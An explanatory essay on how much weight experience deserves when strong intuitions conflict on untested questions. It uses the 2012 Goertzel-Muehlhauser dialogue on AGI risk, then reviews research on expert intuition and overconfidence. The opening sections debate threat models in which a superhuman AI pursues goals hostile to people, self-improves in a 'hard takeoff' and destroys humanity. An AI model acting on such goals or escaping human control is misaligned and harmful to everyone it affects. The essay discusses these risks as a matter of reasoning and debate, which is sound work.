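# Conflicting Intuitions About Untested Questions: How Much Should Experience Count?

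## What is the problem when strong intuitions conflict and nobody can check them?

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning and whose grounds its holder cannot fully state. People act on intuitions all the time and usually find out fairly soon if they were wrong. A cook tastes the soup, and an investor sees next month's price. An untested question is one whose answer nobody has observed and for which no close precedent exists, so people cannot check their intuitions about it in this way. They can still feel certain of opposite answers. Often one side has spent years on something that looks relevant while the other has not, and it is unclear how much that experience should count.

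In the dispute over advanced AI, people have strong, conflicting intuitions that nobody can check. Advanced AI here means AI systems, including ones nobody has built yet, that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Two people who disagreed about it in 2012 left an unusually frank record of how much of their disagreement rested on intuition.

### The Muehlhauser-Goertzel dialogue

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with general ability at or beyond the human level. Ben Goertzel chaired an AI company, Novamente, and led work on OpenCog, an open-source AGI design that he thought was about half implemented. They wrote to each other from January to May 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the first half of the exchange, opens with the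 points on which Muehlhauser thought they agreed, namely that AGI was likely within the century, that it could end human existence, and that making it go well would take careful effort.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed about what a finished AGI would do. Goertzel expected a completed OpenCog to start as something like a gifted but ignorant child, which people would teach by living and working with it. He had a strong intuition that an AGI with a sensible design and a good upbringing would turn out benevolent. Muehlhauser thought a superhuman AGI would almost certainly steer the world towards something other than what people want, because human wants are complex and fragile and people do not understand them well enough to specify them.

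Behind this lay an older quarrel. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, had given the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably bring about the end of humanity. He could not find the argument for it in writing, so he put one together from conversations and scattered posts:

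- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into disregard for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff" that people could not stop.
- A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without provable safety will very probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

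Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and had much less sympathy for the rest, though he admitted he had no firm sense of the odds for the last step either. His main objection was to the form of the argument. He wrote that pointing out that something frightening is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

In the dialogue, Goertzel illustrated this with a class he remembered at Rutgers University in 2010. By his account, Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer who later wrote a paper with Muehlhauser, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When asked why, she said that a random mind was unlikely to be friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she then argued only that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high. This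 is one participant's paraphrase of an argument he thought he had won, so it deserves some caution. But Muehlhauser conceded the main point, writing that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Singularity Institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write such an argument himself.

Goertzel had no rigorous argument for his side either, as he acknowledged. He doubted that a highly intelligent machine could stay devoted to an absurd goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

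In his closing remark in May, he said that intuition in these discussions works like a puppet-master, pulling the strings of reason, and he gave examples from both sides. People at the Singularity Institute felt that AGI without proven safety would very probably kill everyone, but they could defend only the claim that a superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone". They also felt that nearly all intelligent systems would converge on the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals, but their arguments showed only that certain goals are useful for a "wide range" of systems. He himself felt sure that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and, with a proper upbringing, would be benevolent, but he could defend only the claim that it seemed plausible that OpenCog might reach that level and might be benevolent.

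The defensible versions of the two claims, that a superhuman AGI might kill everyone and that a carefully raised OpenCog might be benevolent, do not conflict. A later commenter on the exchange made nearly the same observation. If "might" means only that the probability is above zero, Goertzel's critics already agreed with him, and the remaining question was how high the probability is. The arguments gave almost no guidance on that. Nearly all of the disagreement was about what each man believed beyond what he could argue for, and those beliefs rested on intuition alone.

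### Parties and onlookers

The dialogue had also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. Wei Dai (2012) quoted the remark there in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* (the misspelling is in the original title) and asked what people should do about disagreements of this sort, both as participants, who hold one of the conflicting intuitions, and as bystanders, who may have no strong intuition of their own but must still decide what to believe.

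An onlooker can read every argument the two parties offer and still, in a case like this one, end up with two compatible statements about what might happen, because the arguments leave out whatever makes each party confident. Wei Dai guessed that onlookers in practice judge how reliable each party's intuitions are and weight the two positions accordingly. To each party, their own intuition feels like knowledge, but they cannot lay out the grounds for it for anyone else to inspect. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said he would listen carefully to rational arguments against his view, and would give up his work if one showed that it was probably going to destroy humanity. But if his intuition conflicted with someone else's, he would probably follow his own, being "a fairly stubborn maverick kind of guy".

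How strongly each party feels does not help an onlooker much. According to Scientific American's *Intuitions, scientific methodology, and the challenge of not getting fooled*, having a strong intuition is not empirical evidence that it is true. Philosophers, who routinely appeal to intuitions, have proposed stricter rules. Mizrahi's *More Intuition Mongering* argues that such an appeal is strong only if the relevant experts agree on the intuition and intuitions of that kind track the truth. His reply to a critic, *On appeals to intuition*, adds that when experts disagree, a claim is no more probable because it seems true to one of them.

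Under Mizrahi's rule, an onlooker to the AGI dispute would set both intuitions aside. That may be right, but Mizrahi had in mind professional philosophers, who have broadly the same training, so when two of them disagree there is no evident reason to prefer either. Goertzel and Muehlhauser had quite different careers. Before an onlooker can conclude that the relevant experts are split, someone has to decide which experience makes a person a relevant expert.

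In the comments under Wei Dai's post, one person thought that any conclusion resting mainly on intuition should cause concern, since many results in topology and set theory are counterintuitive. Another answered that mathematicians could make no progress without intuition. The reply was that a mathematician's intuition often draws unconsciously on years of experience with similar problems, whereas nobody had much experience with AGI. The commenter concluded that when two strong intuitions about AGI contradict each other, it is not clear which deserves more attention.

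This seems a fair description of 2012, but it treats both sides as having equally little experience, and other people in the thread disagreed about that. One gave Goertzel credit because his intuitions came from work on an actual design. Another saw no reason to think his intuitions were much better than the Singularity Institute's.

### Facts, values and intuitions

Some stubborn disagreements can be settled by looking up the answer. Two people who disagree about the height of a mountain may both feel strongly about it, but they can check an atlas, so they don't need a theory of whose intuition to trust.

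A conflict of values is different. Two neighbours can agree on how much power a new dam will supply and which farms it will flood, and still disagree about whether to build it because one cares more about the farms. No later observation of the dam will show that either was mistaken. Intuition also plays a large role in such conflicts. *Are intuitions good evidence* (2011) describes a school of ethics, the intuitionists, who hold that a person can see, without argument, that certain general moral principles are true. Whether or not they are right, a long record of correct predictions does not obviously qualify someone to recognise such principles.

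Questions about values are easy to confuse with questions about what would happen, and Goertzel and Muehlhauser confused them for a while. When Goertzel called the Mickey Mouse goal stupid, Muehlhauser asked what he meant. The goal was certainly stupid by Goertzel's own goals, but a machine with other goals would have no reason to care. Muehlhauser then asked whether a machine far more capable than any human, if given this goal, would decide to change it, which didn't depend on anyone's taste. He thought this unlikely. Goertzel's intuition was that a real system with such a goal, if one could exist at all, would drift away from it. They disagreed about what would happen, and in 2012 nobody had seen such a system keep its goal or abandon it. Their values were close, since both thought involuntary death was bad and wanted AGI to benefit people.

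On other questions, it is hard to say what observation would help. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows a program for answering in Chinese but understands no Chinese, and concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand it either. *Are intuitions good evidence* reports critics' reply that there is no reason to expect human intuitions about intelligence and understanding to be reliable. An observer who watched the man produce perfect Chinese for a hundred years might be no closer to an answer. The argument about AGI is easier to test, because a benevolent system and a murderous one would eventually behave differently.

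In 2010 Goertzel proposed building early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment, so that humanity could decide on the next step with far better knowledge. As he recognised, this plan is reasonable only to someone who already doubts the Scary Idea. Anyone who accepts that idea must fear that one of the early systems will take off and destroy everyone before the study is finished. The parties therefore disagreed about whether it was safe to look for the answer, as well as about the answer itself.

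### What kind of experience each side has

A claim that one side of such a dispute has more experience can describe quite different situations. Suppose a harbour pilot and a passenger disagree about whether a ship will clear the bottom of a channel. If the pilot has taken two hundred ships of that draught through the channel, she has experience of the very thing in dispute. If nobody has ever charted or sailed it, she has experience only of other, similar channels. If the disagreement is instead between two passengers who have never steered a boat, both have little or no relevant experience.

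When the pilot knows the channel, an onlooker should ask her what happened on earlier passages. When two passengers disagree, neither has experience to ask about, so the onlooker can only weigh their arguments. The hard case is the pilot at the mouth of the uncharted channel. She knows a great deal that the passenger does not, and some of it surely applies, but neither of them can say in advance how much.

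If a question is truly untested, nobody has experience of the exact thing in dispute. Anyone who did would have seen how it turned out in at least some instances, so there would already be an answer or a close precedent. When someone in the dispute appeals to experience, then, that experience is of something else, and an onlooker has to ask how much it should count.

A person can work with something for years without ever seeing the outcome in dispute. An engineer may know every valve of a new reactor but have no experience of how it behaves in an earthquake, because there has not been one. On that question, she is in the same position as the pilot at the uncharted channel. The same would be true of the builders of a human-level AI who had only ever watched it under close supervision, if the question were what it would do unsupervised.

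By 2012, Goertzel had experience of something similar. He had been running companies that tried to build AGI since at least 2000, and none of their programs had come near human-level general intelligence. Muehlhauser had joined the Singularity Institute only in September 2011. His colleagues there had thought about the dangers of AGI for more than a decade but had not observed the outcomes they were thinking about.

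Both sides may have had some relevant experience, though. A commenter under Wei Dai's post suggested that intuitions about a well-raised AGI could draw on how often well-raised people and animals turn out benevolent, how often existing AI tools do harm, and how well attempts to pass values from one species to another have gone. A parent or a dog trainer has some of this experience that many programmers lack. People can nearly always find something in their past that resembles an untested question in some respect, so it is rare for neither side to have any relevant experience, and they usually disagree about which resemblance matters.

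Thirteen years after the dialogue, the builders' side was making its claim to experience more openly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had led the founding of the Singularity Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. Goertzel replied in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he presented as a response "from the Front Lines of AGI Development." He recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company in 2000 to persuade its staff to slow down or stop. In a passage that Clark (2025) quotes in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Goertzel granted that nobody can know for certain that AGI will not lead to extinction, but he objected to concluding from this that everybody dies. He had made much the same objection a decade earlier in *Superintelligence* (2015), an article on Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, where he complained that people discuss arguments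 that disaster is possible as if they showed that it is likely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also work on AI, and their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they protested that there was no standard argument for them to answer and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offered little evidence.

These writers have built AI systems, and their complaint about missing arguments may well be sound. But its soundness does not depend on their experience, because anyone can see when an argument shows only that something might happen. Their experience would have to count as support for their own confidence that things will go well. Yet Goertzel had admitted in 2012 that his arguments for that confidence were incomplete too, and the systems he had worked on were not the ones in dispute.

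## How does an intuition built on long experience differ from one formed with little?

People who want experience to count in a dispute like Goertzel and Muehlhauser's assume that it improves intuition. Psychologists have studied this assumption from two directions. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying professionals who made good decisions quickly under pressure, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his on experiments in which people's intuitive judgments turned out to be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found much less of it than they had expected. Both thought that an intuition can be skilled, drawing on patterns learned from many earlier cases, or heuristic, relying on a mental shortcut such as answering an easier question.

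### Skilled intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein took their definition of skilled intuition from Herbert Simon, a psychologist and early AI researcher, who wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer.

People often recognize things without being able to explain how. A man hears his sister say hello on the phone and knows that she is tired. He has heard her voice thousands of times, and something in its pitch or pace matches the occasions when she was tired, though he would have trouble saying what. A small child tells a dog from a cat in the same way and would have even more trouble explaining how. According to Simon, an expert's hunch works the same way, except that the expert has stored patterns that most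 people never had occasion to learn.

Much of the early evidence came from chess, where a record of wins and losses shows who is skilled. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters generally spotted the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often did not consider the best moves at all. William Chase and Simon argued in 1973 that masters were recognising patterns. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 of them and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them. A familiar arrangement of pieces brings a good move to mind, so the master does not have to calculate everything that might follow.

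Chase and Simon also tested memory by letting players look at a position for five seconds and then asking them to rebuild it on an empty board. When the position came from a real game, a master put back far more pieces than a beginner. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. A generally better memory would have helped on the random boards too, so the master must have been remembering familiar groups of pieces. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed experiments of this sort and found that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards. They explained that even a random board contains a few familiar groups by accident, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

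Chess players at least have a board that holds still. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have to decide while the building burns. The researchers expected that commanders would save time by comparing only two options. In fact the commanders usually came up with a single option and did not compare it with anything. Klein's account of how they did it, the recognition-primed decision model, runs as follows:

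1. The commander recognises the situation as similar to ones met before, and a plausible course of action comes to mind with it.
2. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular building.
3. If nothing goes wrong in imagination, the commander gives the order.
4. If something does go wrong, the commander changes the plan to fix it.
5. If no easy fix exists, the commander takes the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

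Suppose a commander's first thought is to send a crew up the inside stairs. He pictures the stairs burning through behind them once they reach the second floor, and orders a ladder to the window instead. Only the first thought was an intuition in the strict sense. The check that followed was deliberate, but it also relied on what he had learned from other fires about how fast stairs burn. Commanders in the study had built their patterns over more than a decade, partly from real fires and partly from fires they had imagined or talked through.

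Researchers have since found the same way of deciding among military commanders, system designers and managers of offshore oil installations. These studies are better evidence of how experienced people decide than of how often they are right. Chess players have ratings, but field researchers mostly identify experts by asking their colleagues, as Kahneman and Klein explain. If other firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less far under a certain captain, that captain counts as an expert. Colleagues probably know who is good, but their opinion is a looser standard than a chess rating.

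### Intuitions without learned patterns

An answer usually comes to mind even when a person has no relevant patterns in memory. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle that Shane Frederick studied. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The right answer is five cents, but nearly everyone thinks of ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Although checking takes a few seconds, about half the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

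Another of their examples shows more exactly what goes wrong. Julie is about to graduate from university, and she could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her grade point average, most people immediately think of a high number. They have judged how remarkable it is to read at four and then picked a grade that is about equally remarkable. Psychologists call it attribute substitution when a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing.

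The size of the mistake depends on how closely early reading and later grades go together. Statisticians express this as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if reading age carries no information about grades and 1 if it fixes them exactly. When both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best simple prediction is

predicted grade = *r* × reading precocity.

In an invented example, Julie is two standard deviations ahead of the average child in reading, the average grade is 3.0, and one standard deviation of grades is 0.4. The intuitive prediction matches her grade to her precocity, which gives 3.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.8. If the correlation is 0.3, the better prediction is 3.0 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.24, a little above average. The intuitive prediction would be right only if the correlation were 1, and the real correlation is far lower.

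Experienced professionals also judge by resemblance. Baseball scouts gave too much weight to whether a young player looked like a successful one. In Kahneman and Amos Tversky's first joint study, in 1969, the participants were experts in statistics and research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks. When asked how many subjects an experiment needed, they followed their intuitions and chose badly, even though they knew how to calculate the number. Even after years in a profession, people may have some intuitions that do not come from skill.

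In anchoring, a number that people have just heard pulls their next estimate towards it. One group might be asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000, before both estimate the average price. Based on earlier experiments, Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000, half the distance between the anchors. The high number makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. Both groups then estimate quite carefully, but from a skewed sample of cars, and they confidently deny that the first question affected them.

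Intuitions based on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, are often right. Kahneman and Tversky thought from the start that these shortcuts were generally useful, and people could hardly get through a day without them. But they are less trustworthy than intuitions based on specific experience. Their errors also tend to run in the same direction, so people who use the same shortcut can all agree and still be wrong.

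### Experiments that compare levels of experience

If skilled intuition is recognition, then people with experience should gain more from going with their first impression than people without experience. *When should I trust my gut?* (Dane, Rockmann and Pratt, 2012) reports two laboratory tests of this, one about basketball and one about telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Each study included people with more and less expertise, and the researchers had some decide intuitively and others analytically. Hodges, in Rice University's press release on the work, reports that experts clearly outperformed novices when both decided intuitively but did no better than novices when both analysed. Experts did about as well by intuition as by analysis.

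So trusting their first impression neither helped nor hurt the experts. The lack of a difference between experts and novices under analysis is harder to interpret. Analysis may have helped the novices catch up, or the studies may have been too small to show an advantage that experts still had. The researchers also chose tasks that suit intuition because people cannot break them down into smaller steps. In Medical Xpress' *In decision-making, it might be worth trusting your gut* (2012), Dane said that intuition is less suited to problems that have a set method of solution, such as math problems.

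A novice's confidence can grow faster than their accuracy. *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, reports six studies of how confidence changes as novices learn. In four of them, participants learned a new task from repeated examples, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that only sometimes indicated a particular disease. According to Annie Duke's *BAD NEWS IN THE EVENT OF A ZOMBIE APOCALYPSE*, which draws on an article that Sanchez and Dunning wrote for a business magazine, participants began with an average accuracy of 55% and thought they were right about 50% of the time. Soon afterwards, their accuracy was still under 60%, but they thought they were right 73% of the time.

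Sanchez and Dunning traced this "beginner's bubble" to theories that participants had formed after only a few cases. A symptom that accompanies a disease 60% of the time will appear with it in three patients in a row about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). A participant who saw such a run could mistake it for a rule, having seen too few cases to know that it was partly luck. Later cases contradicted some of the theories. Confidence then levelled off while accuracy kept improving slowly, until confidence began to rise again. In the remaining two studies, Sanchez and Dunning saw a similar curve across people's lives, with young adults' ratings of their own financial literacy rising much faster than their actual knowledge.

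In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) had 86 American undergraduates diagnose imaginary patients with illnesses such as measles and meningitis, and gave some of the students a little knowledge directly. One group got no help, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. Each patient's symptoms arrived in three stages. At each stage the students picked one of four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. In a second experiment the same students diagnosed new patients and could choose after each of the first two stages whether to see more symptoms. The table gives overconfidence as average confidence minus average accuracy, in percentage points.

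| Group | Overconfidence at stages 1, 2, 3 (first experiment) | Overconfidence at stages 1, 2, 3 (second experiment) | Asked for more symptoms at first and second chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 12, 14, 23 | 16, 22, 18 | 60%, 45% |
| Sheet for five minutes | 26, 36, 37 | 28, 32, 33 | 42%, 33% |
| Sheet throughout | 6, 8, 3 | 12, 13, 12 | 60%, 61% |

The students with five minutes' knowledge were the most overconfident in both experiments and the least inclined to find out more. In the first experiment they were also about nine points less accurate than the other two groups, which accounts for more than half of the difference in overconfidence between them and the students with no sheet. Their extra confidence was therefore smaller than the table suggests. In the second experiment accuracy did not differ between groups, so the difference in overconfidence came mostly from higher confidence.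 Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses only after they had collected the data. Also, the students who kept the sheet had a reference to consult, which is different from having experience. The result supports what Sanchez and Dunning found about people with a little knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about people with a lot.

Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* reports that Joana Gonçalves de Sá and her colleagues also found the most overconfidence among people with a fair amount of knowledge. They analyzed four large surveys of scientific knowledge in the United States and Europe, covering 30 years. In a talk that appears in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning described asking students at the end of a course on psychology and law if they knew supposed concepts from the field that he and his colleagues had invented.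 Of these students, 83% claimed some knowledge of the concepts, far more than in a class that had not taken the course.

Critics have long argued that a better-known claim of Dunning's, the Dunning-Kruger effect, is a product of statistical noise. The claim is that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. Luck plays some part in any test score, so the lowest scorers include many who did worse than usual that day, and their opinions of themselves will look inflated even if they are reasonable. Dunning replied in the same talk that researchers know how to correct for this and have examined the effect with those corrections. Whoever is right, the objection has less force against the beginner's bubble. Sanchez and Dunning followed learners from one trial to the next, and Hong and colleagues assigned students to groups at random, so neither result depends on picking out low scorers.

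Long experience seems to reduce overconfidence without removing it. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, a study of skin diagnosis, reports overconfidence at every stage of a medical career, with students the worst judges of their own accuracy. On ten melanoma cases, participants of all ranks together were right 62.8% of the time and 69.2% confident. Tournament chess players get about as much feedback as anyone, since every rated game adjusts a public rating of their strength. Yet Patrick Heck and colleagues found that they are still overconfident, in a 2025 paper cited in APS's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* According to Dunning, players thought their true ability was above their rating by as much as 180 points on average. A player who really was 180 points stronger than an opponent would expect to score about 74% against them. However, players who overrate their own strength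 can still judge a position correctly.

### Why skilled and heuristic intuitions feel alike

The student who thinks the ball costs ten cents and the grandmaster who sees a strong move both reach an answer without working it out. Kahneman and Klein found no internal sign that distinguishes a correct intuition from one produced by a poor shortcut. Checking would help, but it takes effort, and people often do not bother when the answer already seems right.

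In his talk, Dunning gives the example of asking Americans in which US season the earth is closest to the sun. They are about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% correctly choose winter, which is worse than random guessing among the four seasons. Most choose summer, presumably because they have answered a question about when it is hot. Dunning explains their confidence as a result of ordinary thinking, without appealing to vanity, since the mind has enough material to put together a reasonable answer to almost anything.

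Confidence is still some evidence that an answer is right, however. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports four studies of puzzles like the bat and ball, with German, American and Portuguese participants. People who got a puzzle wrong were as confident as people who got a general-knowledge question right, but those who solved the puzzle were even more confident. An observer who knew only each person's confidence could therefore have picked out the correct answers somewhat better than chance. Confidence was least useful for this on puzzles that bring a tempting wrong answer to mind, where an observer would most need the help.

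Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends much more on how well a person's information fits together than on how good it is. Suppose three neighbours all say that the new baker waters the milk, and all three heard it from the same fourth neighbour. Because their stories agree, someone who hears all three will feel surer than someone who hears one, even though there is only one original report. Experience that keeps supplying the same kind of information can raise confidence in the same way.

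The psychologist Stuart Oskamp found something similar in the 1960s when he gave clinicians information about a single patient in stages and asked for a new judgment at each stage. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, confidence rose substantially while accuracy improved only modestly. Their own students showed a milder version of this effect. In the first experiment, students gave their chosen illness and one of its rivals the same confidence 34.4% of the time at the first stage and 19.9% at the third. They increasingly favoured one illness, but their diagnoses had not become reliably more accurate.

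People may also think their information supports an answer more strongly than it does. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, found that people distort information while they are still making up their minds, and that this adds to their overconfidence. Someone who leans towards an answer tends to read the next piece of evidence as favouring it, and then becomes more sure because of that evidence.

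Kahneman had met the problem as a young man in the Israeli army, where he helped assess candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how that person would do in training and eventually in combat. The training school later sent back statistics on their performance, and the assessments turned out to have almost no predictive value. Kahneman felt just as sure about the next candidates, a feeling he later named the illusion of validity.

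## When does long experience make an intuition accurate?

When Kahneman misjudged officer candidates, he felt as sure as a fire commander who reads a building correctly. Since the two cases could not be told apart by confidence, Kahneman and Klein looked at the conditions in which people acquire intuitions, and agreed that two are necessary for accuracy. The person's field must offer valid cues, which are signs reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with feedback on whether earlier judgments were right. If either condition is missing, more years of work may add confidence without adding accuracy.

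### Valid cues

Kahneman and Klein contrast a burning building with a share price. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, because heat weakens timber and steel in regular ways. A commander who has seen enough fires can learn those signs. If a public sign reliably showed that a share would rise next month, traders who noticed it would buy at once, the price would go up today, and the sign would stop being useful. Kahneman and Klein therefore have more reason to trust a commander's hunch that a floor will collapse than a trader's hunch that a share will rise.

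Valid cues can exist before anyone has described them. Kahneman and Klein tell of nurses in a unit for newborn babies who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. Kahneman and Klein give no count of false alarms, so we can't tell from their account how accurate the nurses were overall.

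A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. In poker, the best player at the table loses many hands, yet Kahneman and Klein count it as a high-validity game because a skilled player can learn to identify favourable bets. Suppose a player can spot even-money bets that she will win 55% of the time. She will lose almost half of them, but she has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and an over 99% chance after 1,000. The link between what she sees and her chance of winning is stable. A single hand, won or lost, is therefore poor evidence of a player's skill.

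### Enough practice, with feedback

The amount of practice people need varies widely, and a child needs far less to recognise dogs than a chess master needs to recognise positions. Talent matters too, since most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters. Kahneman and Klein describe good feedback as rapid and unequivocal. A poker player gets such feedback at the end of each hand she plays out.

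A field can have valid cues that its professionals have had no chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters fighting a skyscraper fire after unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the steel. The steel still behaved regularly, but the firefighters had not practised on buildings in that condition.

### Professionals against simple rules

Much of the evidence that professional experience may not be enough to make intuition accurate comes from comparisons with statistical rules. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or violent behaviour. The rules used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

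These rules were simple. A linear rule multiplies each piece of information by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, which looks back on Meehl's book after 25 years, gives the example of using students' test scores, grades and ratings of their recommendation letters to predict how professors will later rate them as new PhDs. A linear rule predicts these ratings better than trained people do by intuition.

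Later results were less one-sided. According to Kahneman and Klein, a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons found that the rules did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Most of the tasks offered only weak cues, which a rule applies the same way every time. The studies did not show professionals missing an obvious, reliable sign.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured the benefit of that sameness. He used judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The hospitals had already diagnosed the patients. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. The resulting model of the clinician contained no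 information about the hospitals' diagnoses.

Even so, 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

The explanation is partly arithmetic. Accuracy here is the correlation with the true diagnosis. Goldberg used these equations:

model's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

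clinician's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best linear rule, and *G* is how closely the clinician's model agrees with that rule. *R*ₛ is how consistently the clinician follows that model from one patient to the next. *C* is the accuracy of the part of the clinician's judgment that fixed weights cannot capture, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

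On average *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The clinician's is 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24, plus about 0.05 for the subtler judgments. That comes to 0.29, close to the 0.28 Goldberg observed. The clinicians had some insight that their models lacked, but they lost slightly more accuracy by departing from their own habits when they were tired or distracted, or for no reason at all.

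A gap of 0.03 is small, and other comparisons in the study matter more. A formula that added three of the test's scales and subtracted two reached 0.44, while the best clinician reached 0.39. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings reached 0.35, better than the typical clinician or the typical model, because individual lapses tend to cancel out. The best linear rule reached only 0.46, so the profiles did not offer strong cues.

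None of this shows that experience is worthless. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians could be better than novices and still lose to a formula. Meehl and Goldberg compared professionals with rules, but measuring what experience adds would require comparing more experienced professionals with less experienced ones.

### Experts against newspaper readers

In a study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock examined long-term forecasts of political and economic events by highly educated and experienced experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, it was clear after fifteen years that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained people who read newspapers.

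Kahneman and Klein blame the field, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. As an example, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have gone differently, but nobody could have said how.

Their conclusion may be right, but Tetlock's result does not establish it, because long-term political forecasting fails the second condition as well as the first. Someone who forecasts the state of a country ten years ahead waits ten years for an answer, makes few such forecasts in a career, and can often argue afterwards about what the forecast meant. Experts would therefore learn little even if valid cues existed. The example of the three eggs shows that some turns of history are unpredictable, but not that the whole task is impossible. Still, which condition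 failed makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust the experts' intuitions.

### Which professions develop skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had formed opposite impressions of experts because they had studied different fields. Researchers on decision-making had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly. Cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. Shanteau reviewed the evidence and sorted professions as follows.

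| Experienced people perform well | Experienced people perform poorly |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Test pilots, chess masters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts |

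Shanteau looked for features of the work that separated the columns, and his list included predictable outcomes, good feedback, the amount of experience, and material that does not change while the expert examines it. A grain inspector judges much the same thing every day, whereas a personnel selector judges people who will change after being hired, in jobs that may also change. Prestige and length of training do not separate the columns. Psychiatrists train for many years, and grain inspectors presumably for far fewer.

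Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced, because that depends on what every other investor already knows.

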